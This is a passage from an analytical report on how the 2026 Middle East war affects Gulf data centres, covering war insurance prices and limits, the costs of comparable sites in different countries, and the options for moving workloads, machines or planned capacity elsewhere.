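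Prices since April are harder to establish. Aon's quote still appears to be the latest public price for a building in the Gulf. In May, the broker Willis expected political risk rates there to rise by as much as 20–30%, according to its *Geopolitical instability, digital infrastructure are reshaping global insurance markets* (2026). Political risk insurance covers many things besides missiles, so that forecast may not reflect the price of war cover. In June, war and political violence cover still cost "multiples of prior pricing", according to a summary of Howden Re's findings in Browne Jacobson's *Middle East conflict could become costliest political violence loss on record*. In March, according to Wells' *Continued Middle East conflict drives ‘new equilibrium’ in terrorism and political violence* (2026), the broker WTW had predicted that prices would ease if the fighting died down, though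 not to their old level, but the June ceasefire lasted only a few weeks.

The evidence on coverage limits is better. In June, the reinsurance broker Marsh Re arranged a new consortium of insurers that can offer up to $47.5 million per risk in the Middle East and $345 million elsewhere. Marsh Re's *Global Specialties 2026 Market Update* (2026) presents this as a sign that insurers are not retreating. The consortium's cover alone would insure 1.6% of the example facility in the Gulf, though an owner can combine it with other policies.

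American owners may find it hard to get war cover for data centres in the Middle East. At the July renewals, many reinsurers were declining risks in the region that involved Western interests, according to Howden Re, and small policies on single sites were much easier to place than large programmes. An Amazon data centre could therefore be harder to insure than a locally owned warehouse on the same street.

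The limits are low partly because war insurance is a small business. Marsh Re puts worldwide premiums for war, terrorism and political violence at about $2.5 billion a year, and Howden Re at about $1.5 billion. On either estimate, a total loss of the example facility, if fully insured, would exceed a year's worldwide premiums. Marsh Re reports talk of more than $2 billion in Middle Eastern losses and expects the first loss-making year since the 11 September 2001 attacks. Howden Re thinks insured losses could exceed $3 billion.

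### What a premium tells an owner about the danger

It is tempting to read Aon's price as a 5% chance of losing the building. An insurer's price also covers its expenses, its profit and the capital it must hold in case many customers claim at once. As a share of the cover, it can be written roughly as:

premium rate = (1 + *λ*) × *p* × *k*

where *k* is the average share of the cover that the insurer pays after a damaging attack, and *λ* is what economists call the loading factor, the extra charge on top of expected claims. If there were no loading and every attack used up the whole policy, a 5% rate would mean a 5% probability. If the insurer charges twice its expected claims (*λ* = 1), the probability is only 2.5%. But if an attack also typically destroys $41 million of equipment under a $100 million policy, it is back up to about 6%.

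By the same arithmetic, an insurer willing to cover the whole $3 billion site would probably charge an average rate below 5%, so full cover would cost less than $150 million. The insurer is most likely to pay out on the first $100 million of cover, and a drone that ruined a dozen racks would not cause a large enough loss to reach the last billion. A 5% rate on the full amount would make sense only if a hit were likely to destroy most of the site or the policy also paid for lost income. The $150 million figure is still useful for comparing the costs of the options.

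Insurers add a high loading to the expected loss in a war because one campaign can damage many insured buildings at once. A fire insurer with customers in a hundred cities can count on most of their buildings not burning in the same week, but a war insurer in the Gulf can't rely on losses being spread out in this way. Loading is also high because the customers who rush to buy are often those with the most reason to worry. Marsh Re describes a surge of requests from Middle Eastern companies for war cover they had not bought before.

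Premiums can also be far too low. In October 2025, five months before the strikes, WTW's *Insurance Marketplace Realities 2026* (2025) forecast that political violence rates would stay flat or rise by up to 5%. Peiser estimated that insurers had $50 billion of war policies active in the Middle East at the old, lower premiums. At $250,000 per $100 million of cover, those policies would have brought in $125 million a year, and losses of $2–3 billion would equal 16 to 24 years of that income.

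April's prices look less extreme beside those losses. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimates the region's land-based exposure at $70–80 billion, more than Aon does, according to Business Insurance's *Middle East war risk exposure up to $80B* (2026). Losses of $2–3 billion on $50–80 billion of cover are 2.5–6%. On this crude measure, a 5% premium was close to insurers' losses per dollar of cover. The average includes hotels and offices that Iran never named as targets, so it may understate the danger to an American data centre.

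If insurers had changed only their estimate of *p*, the twentyfold price rise would imply a pre-war estimate of about a one in twenty chance of war each year. They probably never made such an estimate. Competition alone can lower prices, as it did in the United States, where terrorism cover became 10.4% cheaper in late 2025. Claims Journal's *Buyer’s Market* (2026) warns that the lower price does not necessarily reflect a smaller threat.

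An owner is therefore better off estimating the probability separately and using the premium as a check. If the estimate is far below the probability implied by the premium, the owner may reasonably go without cover, provided it could survive the loss. Amazon could survive a $3 billion loss, which would be about 7% of AWS's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but a company with a large loan and only one building could not survive losing that building.

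### How lenders and tenants react

According to Morgan Lewis, many loan agreements and leases require continuous war cover from insurers with specified credit ratings. If the cover lapses or drops below the required amount, the borrower may be in breach even if the building is undamaged, and the lender may eventually be able to demand early repayment. Insurers can often cancel war policies at seven days' notice or less. Peiser's account suggests that policies on Gulf buildings mostly kept their old terms, unlike those on tankers, but an owner whose policy expired in March had to renew in a market that had almost closed. Abbott (2026) reports in *PRI market pauses accepting new Gulf political violence risks* that political risk underwriters had paused new political violence business in key Gulf states by 4 March.

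If a bank had lent $800 million against the shell of the example facility and the owner could insure only $100 million, insurance would cover one-eighth of the loan. The bank could ask the parent company for a guarantee, charge more interest, lend less, or waive the insurance requirement and carry the risk itself. A large technology company can easily give such a guarantee, so scarce insurance favours the biggest firms over independent landlords.

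The tenant has its own $1.8 billion of chips and servers in the building, which the landlord's policy on the shell would not normally cover. If insurers will cover only about $100 million at one address, landlord and tenant may compete for the same cover. Even in peacetime, insurers worry about covering too much at one site. They can take on more risk there than they realise because owners sometimes buy separate policies for the building, the equipment and the power plant, according to Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026). A tenant that cannot insure its machines can put them in another country or demand a lower rent to compensate for the risk.

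Large data centres are hard to insure fully even in peacetime. S&P's Delpuech (2026) writes in *Boom in Hyperscale Data Centers Puts Re/Insurers to the Test* that one campus can hold $20–30 billion of insurable property, while policies for bridges and tunnels typically stop at $5–10 billion. He expects owners to keep bearing much of the risk to computing equipment and income, which account for the largest losses at the example facility.

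The market has been growing quickly to meet this demand. The insurer FM can offer up to $5 billion of cover for some data centres, according to Insurance Insider's *Data centre dispatches*. By late July, Willis estimated that the global market could provide at most $15 billion for a large project, according to InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* (2026). That would leave between a quarter and a half of a $20–30 billion campus uninsured. Rosanes (2026) similarly wrote in November, in *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates*, that up to half of a hyperscale campus's value may have no cover. In peacetime, the example facility is small enough to insure in full against fire and storms.

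Opinions differ on how much this peacetime gap matters. Lenders want cover for the full construction cost, but Swiss Re notes that the largest loss insurers consider plausible is much smaller, since a fire usually damages one building or part of one. Willis thinks many companies are buying more cover than they need. These arguments are reasonable for accidents, but in a war an attacker can aim at several buildings on the same night and come back for the rest. The lenders' demand for full cover is therefore more reasonable in the Gulf, although owners there cannot meet it.

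Delpuech expects lenders and investors to shift towards assets that owners can credibly restore after a loss. Restoring them takes more than money, since even a fully insured owner in Bahrain would have to wait for transformers, persuade engineers to return and obtain permission to import new American chips.

### Should governments provide the cover?

When private insurers withdraw, governments sometimes help provide cover. WTW's *The Terrorism Pool Index 2026* (2026) reviews national terrorism insurance programmes in 13 countries, including Britain, France, India and the United States, but no Gulf state. The American programme, a federal backstop for private insurers, will expire at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it. With that support, insurers can offer $1–4 billion of terrorism cover per risk, according to Actuarial Post's *Insurance market remains resilient as terrorism risk evolves*.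 An owner could therefore probably insure the example facility in Texas against terrorism.

In Israel, a state fund compensates owners for direct war damage to their property. A Gulf government that wanted to keep its data-centre industry could promise the same. The Israeli fund is a closer precedent than a terrorism insurance programme, which would not necessarily cover a missile strike by a foreign army.

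The United States has already backed war insurance for ships in this conflict. In April, the insurer Chubb and the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government lender, announced up to $40 billion of cover for vessels passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Uptake was slow. Daily transits averaged 135 in February and had recovered to only 35 by 22 June, according to S&P Global. Insurance can make a voyage affordable without making the crew any safer. No government appears to have set up a comparable programme for data centres.

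The main objection to cheap public cover is that it rewards companies for building in dangerous places. Suppose a government insured the whole example facility for the pre-war premium of $7.5 million a year, when the wartime price was $150 million. The owner would save $142.5 million a year, almost a quarter of the site's yearly capital cost. The subsidy would be smaller than that saving. If private insurers were charging twice their expected claims, the government would expect to pay out $75 million a year, $67.5 million more than it collected in premiums. Even so, the cover could make the Gulf look cheaper than a safer country.

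A company that expects a government to rebuild its data centre, even if the government has not promised to, has less reason to buy insurance or reinforce the building with concrete. Ehrlich and Yin treat free emergency care similarly, as insurance that people get without paying, which gives some of them a reason not to buy a policy.

The argument for public cover is that private insurers may refuse to cover a site worth building because the possible loss is too large for them. A government can spread the cost over decades. It also has more influence over the danger than the owner does. Governments, not Amazon, decided to bomb Iran and to host American bases in Bahrain. A government that had to pay for damaged data centres would have a stronger reason to defend them.

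Government insurance works better for a rich home state than for a small host state. The United Nations Development Programme expected the escalation to cost the region's economies $120 billion to $194 billion, according to Middle East Insurance Review, so a Gulf government would face the largest claims just as its income fell. Either government could limit the subsidy by charging more in exposed places, leaving part of every loss with the owner, and requiring physical protection before it sold a policy. If it charged a premium close to the expected loss, companies would build in the Gulf only where cheap energy, quick permits or nearby customers were worth the extra cost.

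## What the same data centre costs in different countries

An owner who thinks the Gulf is too dangerous needs to know whether a safer country would cost more, and how much more. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, the research organisation GovAI and McKinsey have each modelled a 100 MW data centre in more than one place. An owner can use their results to compare the cost of war with electricity prices, taxes and waiting time.

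### How a location model works

A modeller follows one imaginary data centre from construction to the end of its life, then repeats the calculation with another country's prices. For each year, the modeller takes the expected revenue and subtracts operating costs, tax and capital spending. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so the model discounts each year's result:

value = sum over years *t* of (revenue − operating costs − tax − capital spending) / (1 + *r*)^*t* + resale value / (1 + *r*)^*n*

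Here *r* is the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require, and *n* is the final year of the calculation. Climate affects the result because a hot site needs more electricity for cooling to do the same computing. Time to power determines when revenue starts.

McKinsey leaves out revenue and calculates a levelized cost, the constant price per unit at which the data centre's net present value is zero. That price covers operating costs, debt and an acceptable return for investors.

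Delaying the whole project by a year divides every term in the formula by another (1 + *r*). At a 6% cost of capital, this reduces the value by 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7%, in any country.

### Chips cost much the same everywhere

Chips, servers and networking make up most of an AI data centre's cost, and they sell at similar prices around the world. At American prices, electricity is only about 8% of the example facility's combined annual capital and electricity costs.

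How long the chips last matters far more. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site costs about $7 billion a year if its IT equipment lasts seven years and about $13 billion if it lasts three. How heavily the chips are used matters too. In a study for the Saudi energy research centre KAPSARC, Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues found that most cost savings come from moving a data centre from partial to steady use.

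KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) puts the construction cost of ordinary cloud sites at $8.5 million per megawatt in the United Kingdom and $6.7 million in Spain. At 100 MW, that gap would come to $180 million, or 6% of the example facility's all-in cost. The cost of power and cooling equipment differs by only 8% across Europe. Staff for a 30 MW site cost about $4 million a year in the United States and $2.5 million in the UAE, a trivial difference compared with the cost of the chips.

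Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* gives 2025 prices ranging from $9.5 million per megawatt in Charlotte, North Carolina, to $15.2 million in Tokyo. At those prices, a 100 MW data centre would cost $570 million more in Tokyo than in Charlotte.

Computing costs more in China because the country cannot buy the same chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares 400 MW sites over three years. The Chinese site saves $1.6 billion on construction and more than $200 million on electricity. But Huawei's systems use so much power that the site holds far fewer of them, and it delivers about 128,000 petaflops of usable computing, against 248,000 for the American site. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.) Dividing ChinaTalk's total costs by those figures gives roughly $54,000 per petaflop in China and $42,000 in the United States,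 so computing costs about 30% more in China. McKinsey finds a similar penalty of 30–35% per token, the small unit of text that a language model reads and writes.

### What a late opening costs

The Carnegie study by Phillips-Robins and colleagues covers ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. The hypothetical owner is a hyperscaler that pays for the site with its own cash. It runs the site for twelve years, replacing the chips every four, and at the end values the business at eight times its average yearly operating profit. The model uses a 6% cost of capital after inflation. It averages the case where the owner waits for a grid connection with the case where it runs gas turbines or engines on the site until the connection arrives.

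In this model, an American site is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much of that value the owner would lose.

| Change at the US site | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opens a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opens six months late | $353 million |
| State tax incentives disappear | $338 million |
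| 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one such as Finland's | $60 million |

A company should therefore be willing to pay double the American electricity price to open a year sooner. A year's delay causes a loss of about 5.5%, almost exactly what discounting alone would produce, because the model treats the delayed revenue as postponed rather than lost.

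That is too optimistic for many owners. If the chips for the example facility arrived on time but sat in a warehouse for a year, they would cost $432 million in capital charges while earning nothing. A customer who went to a competitor might never come back, and an AI developer would fall behind in training its next model. However, the cost model counts cash by whole years, so small differences in opening date mean less than they seem to, and a six-month delay costs well over half as much as a twelve-month one.

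Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it takes 22 months to get from project approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Projects in most of the other countries take two to three years. The UAE comes first in the resulting ranking, worth 3.5% more than the United States, which is second. Finland and Canada follow closely, India is fifth and Germany is last. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop to fifth.

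These timelines are the weakest part of the model. The estimates start from 23 American sites in Epoch AI's database, 20 of which had start dates. Sites with their own power took 13 months on average, and grid-powered sites took 25. The model raises those figures to 18 and 30 months because queues are growing and some of the sites were unusually fast. There is much less data for other countries. The 39-month figure for India's grid relies mainly on two projects by the operator Colt that took about three and a half years, but Colt took six years to open a data centre in Mumbai, counting from when it bought the land. The UAE's 22 months depends heavily on Epoch AI's forecast for Stargate UAE, a project the government has since been led to reconsider by the war.

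The model also assumes that computing earns the same revenue everywhere. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to the value of a site, so a price advantage of just over 2% would cancel the UAE's lead. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked cloud prices in January 2026, prices in most of the countries were within 10% of one another, but South Korea's were 23% higher. An owner whose customers in Seoul will pay that price could reasonably ignore South Korea's low ranking.

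### Does the UAE have a cost advantage?

GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compares a 100 MW site in the UAE with one in the United States and finds similar total costs. Construction is cheaper and permits come faster in the UAE, while the United States has cheaper energy, a milder environment and an established data-centre industry.

GovAI concludes that American companies' interest in the UAE does not come from an intrinsic cost advantage. The companies may want subsidies, other business that an investment opens up, or a hedge against delays at home. GovAI's cost estimate is provisional, since nobody had yet built a 100 MW data centre in the UAE, and it leaves out differences in how long large sites wait for a grid connection.

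That omission explains only part of the gap between GovAI's result and Carnegie's. Carnegie prices a three-month delay at $178 million, so the UAE's two-month head start should be worth about $120 million, a third of its $350 million lead. The rest must come from costs, perhaps including tax. In any case, a 3.5% lead is consistent with "similar". The first gigawatt of Stargate UAE also costs about as much per megawatt as the example facility.

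### Costs without the chips

Costs differ much more between countries for a landlord who does not buy chips. McKinsey's *Colocation data centers* models a 100 MW liquid-cooled building, whose tenants bring their own machines, in Northern Virginia, London, northern Sweden, Singapore and the large cities of eastern China. The levelized cost per megawatt-hour of electricity used ranges from roughly $200 in China to nearly $380 in London.

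In China, 55% of that cost is utilities, a little under 30% is power and cooling equipment, and the rest is construction. Electricity in London costs 1.9 times as much as in China, which accounts for nearly 60% of the cost gap between the two. Hot weather raises equipment costs in Singapore, while strict requirements for backup systems can raise them in Sweden and Britain.

At 71% utilisation, the example facility uses about 622,000 megawatt-hours a year, so running it in London would cost about $112 million a year more than in Shanghai, before counting the chips. Over twelve years, at a 6% discount rate, that difference has a present value of about $940 million, considerably more than Carnegie's estimate of the cost of a year's delay. Time to power is the most important factor among countries with moderately priced electricity, but high electricity prices still matter.

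McKinsey nevertheless agrees with Carnegie that speed matters. It says that developers often value schedule over cost, and that grid connections now take more than four years on average. Levelized cost excludes the revenue lost when a site opens late, so McKinsey's figures understate the advantage of countries where sites can open sooner.

The sources that agree about chips are not fully independent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues take their capital costs from Epoch AI, and both use Turner & Townsend's construction index. If Epoch AI's equipment prices are wrong, the error carries over to the Carnegie ranking.

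### Adding the cost of war

McKinsey takes geopolitical conditions as given and does not estimate what they cost, and GovAI's summary mentions neither war nor seizure. Carnegie's main ranking also leaves out the war, but Carnegie adds two wartime scenarios for the UAE. In a short war, projects open six months late, construction costs rise by 10%, and war insurance costs 0.5% of the capital cost each year. The UAE falls 1.7% behind the United States. In a long war, projects open a year late, construction costs rise by 20%, and insurance costs 1% a year. The UAE ranks sixth, 7.8% behind the United States.

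Both insurance rates are far below the 5% that Aon quoted in April. At a 6% cost of capital, paying $1 a year for twelve years costs $8.38 in today's money. The table below uses that factor to estimate how far a higher rate would cut the UAE's 3.5% lead for the example facility. It leaves out tax, construction delays and the wait before opening.

| Yearly cost of war risk | Cost over 12 years, in today's money | UAE compared with US | UAE's rank among Carnegie's ten |
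|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 3.5% ahead | 1st |
| $12.4 million (1% yearly chance of a light strike) | $104 million | 2.5% ahead | 1st |
| $124 million (10% yearly chance of a light strike) | $1.04 billion | 6.9% behind | 5th or 6th |
| $150 million (full cover at the April 2026 rate) | $1.26 billion | 9.1% behind | 6th or lower |

The UAE loses its cost advantage once war risk adds more than about $42 million a year to the owner's costs. That is 1.4% of the example facility's $3 billion cost, and equals the expected yearly loss from a light strike if the chance of one is about 3.4% a year. An owner who expects such a strike less than once in thirty years could still prefer Abu Dhabi on cost.

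Whether the UAE remains cheaper depends on how long the danger lasts. Two years of premiums at $150 million a year would cost $275 million in today's money and leave the UAE slightly cheaper, while three years would cost $401 million and make it more expensive. The calculation also assumes that cover is available, but insurers mostly would not sell it in April.

The same formula can include political risk. If a government has a yearly probability *q* of seizing the site and ending all later income, the modeller replaces 1 + *r* with (1 + *r*) / (1 − *q*). A 1% yearly chance raises a 6% discount rate to about 7.1% and cuts the value of twelve equal yearly incomes by 5.6%, which is more than the UAE's lead. None of the three models has a published adjustment of this kind, although it would apply to every country to some degree.

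### Ranking the safer locations

With the UAE set aside, the United States comes first, but no single study covers all the plausible alternatives.

| Location | Building cost per MW, 2025 | Time to power | Place in Carnegie's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $9.5–9.9 million in Charlotte, Phoenix and Atlanta | 24 months | 2nd |
| Finland | $12.3 million in Helsinki | Probably 2–3 years | 3rd or 4th |
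| Canada | No comparable figure | Probably 2–3 years | 3rd or 4th |
| India | No comparable figure | 39 months by grid | 5th |
| Australia | No comparable figure | More than 2 years for the grid in Queensland | 6th or lower |
| Spain | $10.0 million in Madrid | 3–5 years for the grid | Not included |
| Sweden and Norway | $12.3 million in Stockholm, $12.4 million in Oslo | No comparable figure | Not included |

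The Nordic building prices come from Turner & Townsend's *AI data centre rush raises alarm over construction supply chain*. A 100 MW building costs about $240 million more in Helsinki than in Atlanta, and the cool climate offsets only about $60 million of that. Finland still ranks well because it has cheap power and handles several permits at once. Canada also has cheap power and a cool climate, and it is farther from any likely attacker. Carnegie puts costs in both countries within about 5.5% of those in the United States, so a one-year delay in Texas would make either the better choice.

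India grants building permits quickly but is slow to expand its grid. McKinsey puts the average wait for a non-residential building permit at about 30 days there, compared with 60 in the United States and 200 in Germany. A power line between Indian states, however, typically takes 30 to 36 months. If India could build a year faster, it would rise to second in Carnegie's ranking. A planned tax holiday for foreign-owned data centres could also lift it above the United States. But India exchanged missile and drone strikes with Pakistan in May 2025, so a site near that border would need its own war premium.

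Australia is the hardest country to compare. It is the most remote on the list, and its staff cost slightly less than American staff, according to KPMG. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues could not identify a large AI cluster operating there in June 2026, so its timeline is based on plans.

A data centre costs about as much to build in Spain as in the United States, but the wait for a grid connection is six months to two and a half years longer than Carnegie's estimate for an American one. At Carnegie's price for delay, the extra wait would cost roughly $350 million to $1.4 billion. On-site solar panels and batteries could shorten the wait in Spain and Australia, which both have plenty of sun.

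The choice of site can matter more than the choice of country. OpenAI had the first 147 MW at Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months, while a new data centre in Northern Virginia can wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Scottish sites wait about three years, and those elsewhere in Britain wait five or more. Companies can avoid the wait by generating power from gas on site, but large turbines now take two to three years or longer to arrive. Local opposition can add delay, particularly in the United States.

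### In orbit and under the sea

Putting a data centre in orbit would take it out of reach of drones, but it would be very expensive. If the satellites weighed 20 kilograms per kilowatt of power, a 100 MW site would weigh 2,000 tonnes. At $1,500 per kilogram, about the list price of a SpaceX Falcon Heavy launch, getting it into orbit would cost $3 billion, as much as the whole example facility with its chips. At $200 per kilogram, the level at which Google researchers suggested in 2025 that orbital computing might become competitive, the launches would cost $400 million. Technicians could not easily replace failed chips, and several countries have missiles that can destroy satellites. The data centre would no longer be under a host state's control, but it would still be under the home state's, because the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it under the 1967 Outer Space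 Treaty.

Undersea data centres are closer to ordinary prices. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed cylinder off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 and found that they failed about one-eighth as often as servers on land, but by 2024 it had stopped pursuing the idea. A 24 MW project off Shanghai reportedly costs about $226 million, or $9.4 million per megawatt, which is over 50% more than ChinaTalk's figure for building on land in China. Water protects the servers from drones but makes repairs harder, and the power and data cables still come ashore. The coastal state's law applies in full within 12 nautical miles of land, and only that state can authorise commercial installations out to 200 nautical miles. Beyond that, the data cable has to land in some country, and that country's government can cut it off.

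## Moving out: customers' work, machines and planned capacity

An owner who decides that a country is too dangerous can copy customers' work to another region, ship the machines out, or build the next data centre elsewhere. Copying the work takes hours to weeks and protects customers but not the building. Shipping the machines saves the most expensive equipment, but only if a building with enough power is ready for it. Building elsewhere keeps new investment out of range of attacks but doesn't protect existing sites. After the March strikes, many of Amazon's customers moved their work within days. Companies' decisions about new sites were mixed, and none appears to have announced that it was shipping AI chips out of the Gulf.

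### Copying customers' work

On 2 March, the day after the first strikes, AWS recommended that customers in the Middle East consider moving to regions in the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific, according to a notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Capacity's *The Gulf gamble* (2026) reports that within days AWS was "strongly" recommending that they move. Amazon later asked customers in the affected regions to keep moving and said that many were already running elsewhere. AWS had been giving this advice for six months by September, when Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* presented it as new.

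A customer with a recent backup abroad rents machines in a new region, installs its software, loads the backup, tests the result and redirects its users' traffic. *Complete outage in prod-me-central-1* (2026), by the monitoring software company Grafana, lists much the same steps for the company's customers: setting up a new account in another region, pointing their systems at it, and copying their old dashboards if they could still reach them.

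Several well-known services recovered in days. EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon* reports that Careem, Alaan, Hubpay, the delivery company Talabat and the trading app Sarwa were running again while Amazon's local data centres were still down. It says affected services were recovering by moving to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM also moved its own website and restored missing data by hand from its office systems. A software consultant whose account appears in Bubbles' *When “Multi-Region Strategy” Means “Outrunning a Military Conflict”* needed about a week to move a platform with millions of users from Bahrain to Europe, after the automated migration tools had failed too.

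A link that carries 10 gigabits a second takes about nine days to send a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data. An AI model is much smaller. One with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which the same link can send in under half an hour. An AI company could therefore copy its model out of the Gulf soon after an air-raid warning, but it would still need a data centre elsewhere to run it on.

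AI work is harder to move than ordinary websites, which need so few machines that a large cloud company can usually find them. Renting replacements for the example facility's 38,000 accelerators would cost about $277 million a month at $10 per chip-hour, assuming a supplier had that many available. Justin Copie, who runs the AWS partner Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that people underestimate how scarce computing capacity is, especially for inference.

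Distance also slows the service. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, a Middle East Institute study, Soliman (2026) puts the round trip between the Gulf and South Asian users at 25–40 milliseconds, compared with 150–200 from the US East Coast. He argues that an AI service feels instant at the shorter delay but not at the longer one. The extra delay hardly matters for a chatbot's written answers, but it matters more for a banking app. If the app makes 30 requests, one after another, to a database left in another region, a delay of 100 milliseconds on each adds three seconds, so the customer has to move the database and the software together.

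For banks, however, the law was a bigger obstacle than distance. The UAE's central bank requires them to keep their master records in the country, according to Haunted Lighthouse (2026), a small technology site. Christian notes that customers under such rules could not legally move to a working region abroad and had to wait out the outage. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reports that by 10 March the central bank had given banks short-term permission to move some data to foreign data centres, but found no similar loosening elsewhere in the Gulf. The permission presumably helped, but a bank that had not been allowed to keep a copy abroad beforehand had to get its data out of a damaged region. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, warns that a move to Europe can also raise contractual and tax problems.

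A bank could obey the law by using another cloud company's data centre in the UAE as its backup. That would protect it against a fault at Amazon, but Iran has named Microsoft and Oracle as targets too.

### How Ukraine moved its data

Until February 2022, Ukraine required most government data to stay on servers inside the country. Parliament lifted the restriction a week before Russia invaded, which let ministries use commercial clouds abroad. Amazon then sent suitcase-sized storage devices into Ukraine through Poland, technicians filled them with data, and couriers carried them out. By June, Amazon had moved about 10 petabytes from ministries, universities and companies. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved about 270 applications in less than 45 days.

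The storage devices solved the bandwidth problem. Ten petabytes would have tied up a 10-gigabit link for three months, but they fit in about 125 devices of 80 terabytes each. RUSI points out that if an enemy is targeting American cloud companies as such, a customer that moves from one of their regions to another still depends on a supplier that is a target. Ukraine did not have this problem to the same degree.

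Data moved easily because copying it did not disturb the original, and because Amazon and Microsoft already had powered buildings full of machines in Europe. An owner who ships accelerators has to switch them off first and needs an empty building at the destination.

### Shipping the machines

Transport would be a small part of the cost of moving. A loaded Nvidia rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so the example facility's 530 racks weigh roughly 740 tonnes, or seven or eight loads for a large cargo aircraft. Even at $10 a kilogram, the freight would cost $7.4 million, or 0.4% of the value of the chips, servers and networking. Technicians would have to drain the coolant, disconnect and pack the racks, then reconnect them and test every pipe and cable, which might take weeks or a few months. The owner would also need permission to move American chips to another country.

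The main obstacle to moving the machines is having somewhere to put them. Another shell costs about $1.2 billion and takes around two years to build and connect in the United States. Storing the machines in a warehouse for those two years would cost $864 million in capital charges, nearly half their purchase price. The owner could instead leave them running until the new building was ready, but they would be exposed throughout the period the owner was worried about, and would arrive with half of a four-year working life gone.

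Renting an empty building would be quicker. At the usual colocation rates, 100 MW would cost $15–20 million a month, which revenue from the machines could easily cover. However, a company that finds 100 MW of spare power will usually prefer to use it for the newest chips rather than old racks. Shipping makes sense mainly for nearly new machines when a powered building is already available. Chips that the factory has not yet delivered are far easier to save, since the buyer may only have to change the delivery address.

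### OpenAI's unsigned lease

OpenAI was supposed to be the main customer for the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, a fifth of the planned total. It announced the project in May 2025 but had not signed a lease by September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026), from the Russian newswire ПРАЙМ, reports that the Journal said the deal appeared to have stalled and that OpenAI did not respond to its questions.

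OpenAI has not confirmed a pause. It told Reuters that it was working with the UAE and making "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities needed". It gave a nearly identical answer to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues for *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, and did not mention the lease in either answer.

The war is not the only possible explanation for the delay. Fattah and colleagues report that OpenAI has also pulled back from other international Stargate sites, which Iran was not threatening. In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy, with ten times the capacity of its planned share of the Abu Dhabi campus (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

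OpenAI remains in the UAE. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in November covering energy, investment and public services. Regional funds were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20–30 billion. OpenAI can sell software to the Emirati government and raise money from Emirati funds without putting a large training cluster within range of Iranian missiles, though the funds may want something in return.

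Construction has gone ahead without the lease. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that the first two buildings, with 200 MW of capacity, were complete. G42 may be able to fill them itself or find other tenants, because the United States has made it easier for the company to buy advanced chips. The UAE is reconsidering the later phases and will probably spread them across the country.

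### What other companies did

No large American company has publicly announced that it is leaving the Gulf, and some have added to their plans. Microsoft said in September that its Saudi cloud region would open to customers in November. According to Fattah and colleagues, Amazon agreed to provide up to 50 MW in Saudi Arabia's first "AI Zone" by 2028. That is half the size of the example facility and far smaller than the campuses Gulf governments want. Soliman notes that the investment firm Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund would go ahead.

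Other commitments date from before the war, and the companies have said little about them since. Microsoft planned to invest $15.2 billion in the UAE through 2029, according to AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf. Google had a $10 billion partnership with Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, and Elon Musk's xAI had announced a 500 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia. Latitude Media reported in April that all of these were still under construction. Oracle, G42's partner in the first gigawatt of the campus, did not respond when Reuters asked about changes to the site.

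Forbes' *AI Data Centers Are Now A Big Geopolitical Risk* reported that industry sources had seen no cancellations or loss of confidence in the Gulf. They spoke in spring, before the ceasefire collapsed and Iran fired cruise missiles at Bahrain. Counting cancellations also misses companies that pull back before signing anything. Jacopo Pichelli, who advises data-centre operators in the region, told Fattah and colleagues that by September local investors were undeterred, while some foreign investors were going ahead almost as before and others preferred to wait.

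Most of the Gulf's planned capacity could still go elsewhere. According to JLL figures in Forbes, the Middle East had about 1 gigawatt in operation in spring, 2.2 under construction and 12 in planning. Developers had started building only about 15% of the new capacity. In October, MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) still described the pipeline as almost entirely at the design stage. Humain nevertheless says it is on schedule to build more than 6 gigawatts, and in September it was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion for data centres.

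Some new projects are farther from Iran than Abu Dhabi, which is a few hundred kilometres from the Iranian coast. MEED reported in October that the British company Yamna would build a $1.3 billion AI data centre in Salalah, in southern Oman, more than 1,000 kilometres from that coast.

### When does moving pay?

Suppose the owner of the example facility has not started building. Choosing a safer country would delay the opening by a year and cost $500 million, including the cost of the delay and any higher prices. That figure is plausible, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the cost of a year's delay alone at $543 million. If the owner stays in the Gulf, an attack could destroy the whole $3 billion site at any time during its first five years.

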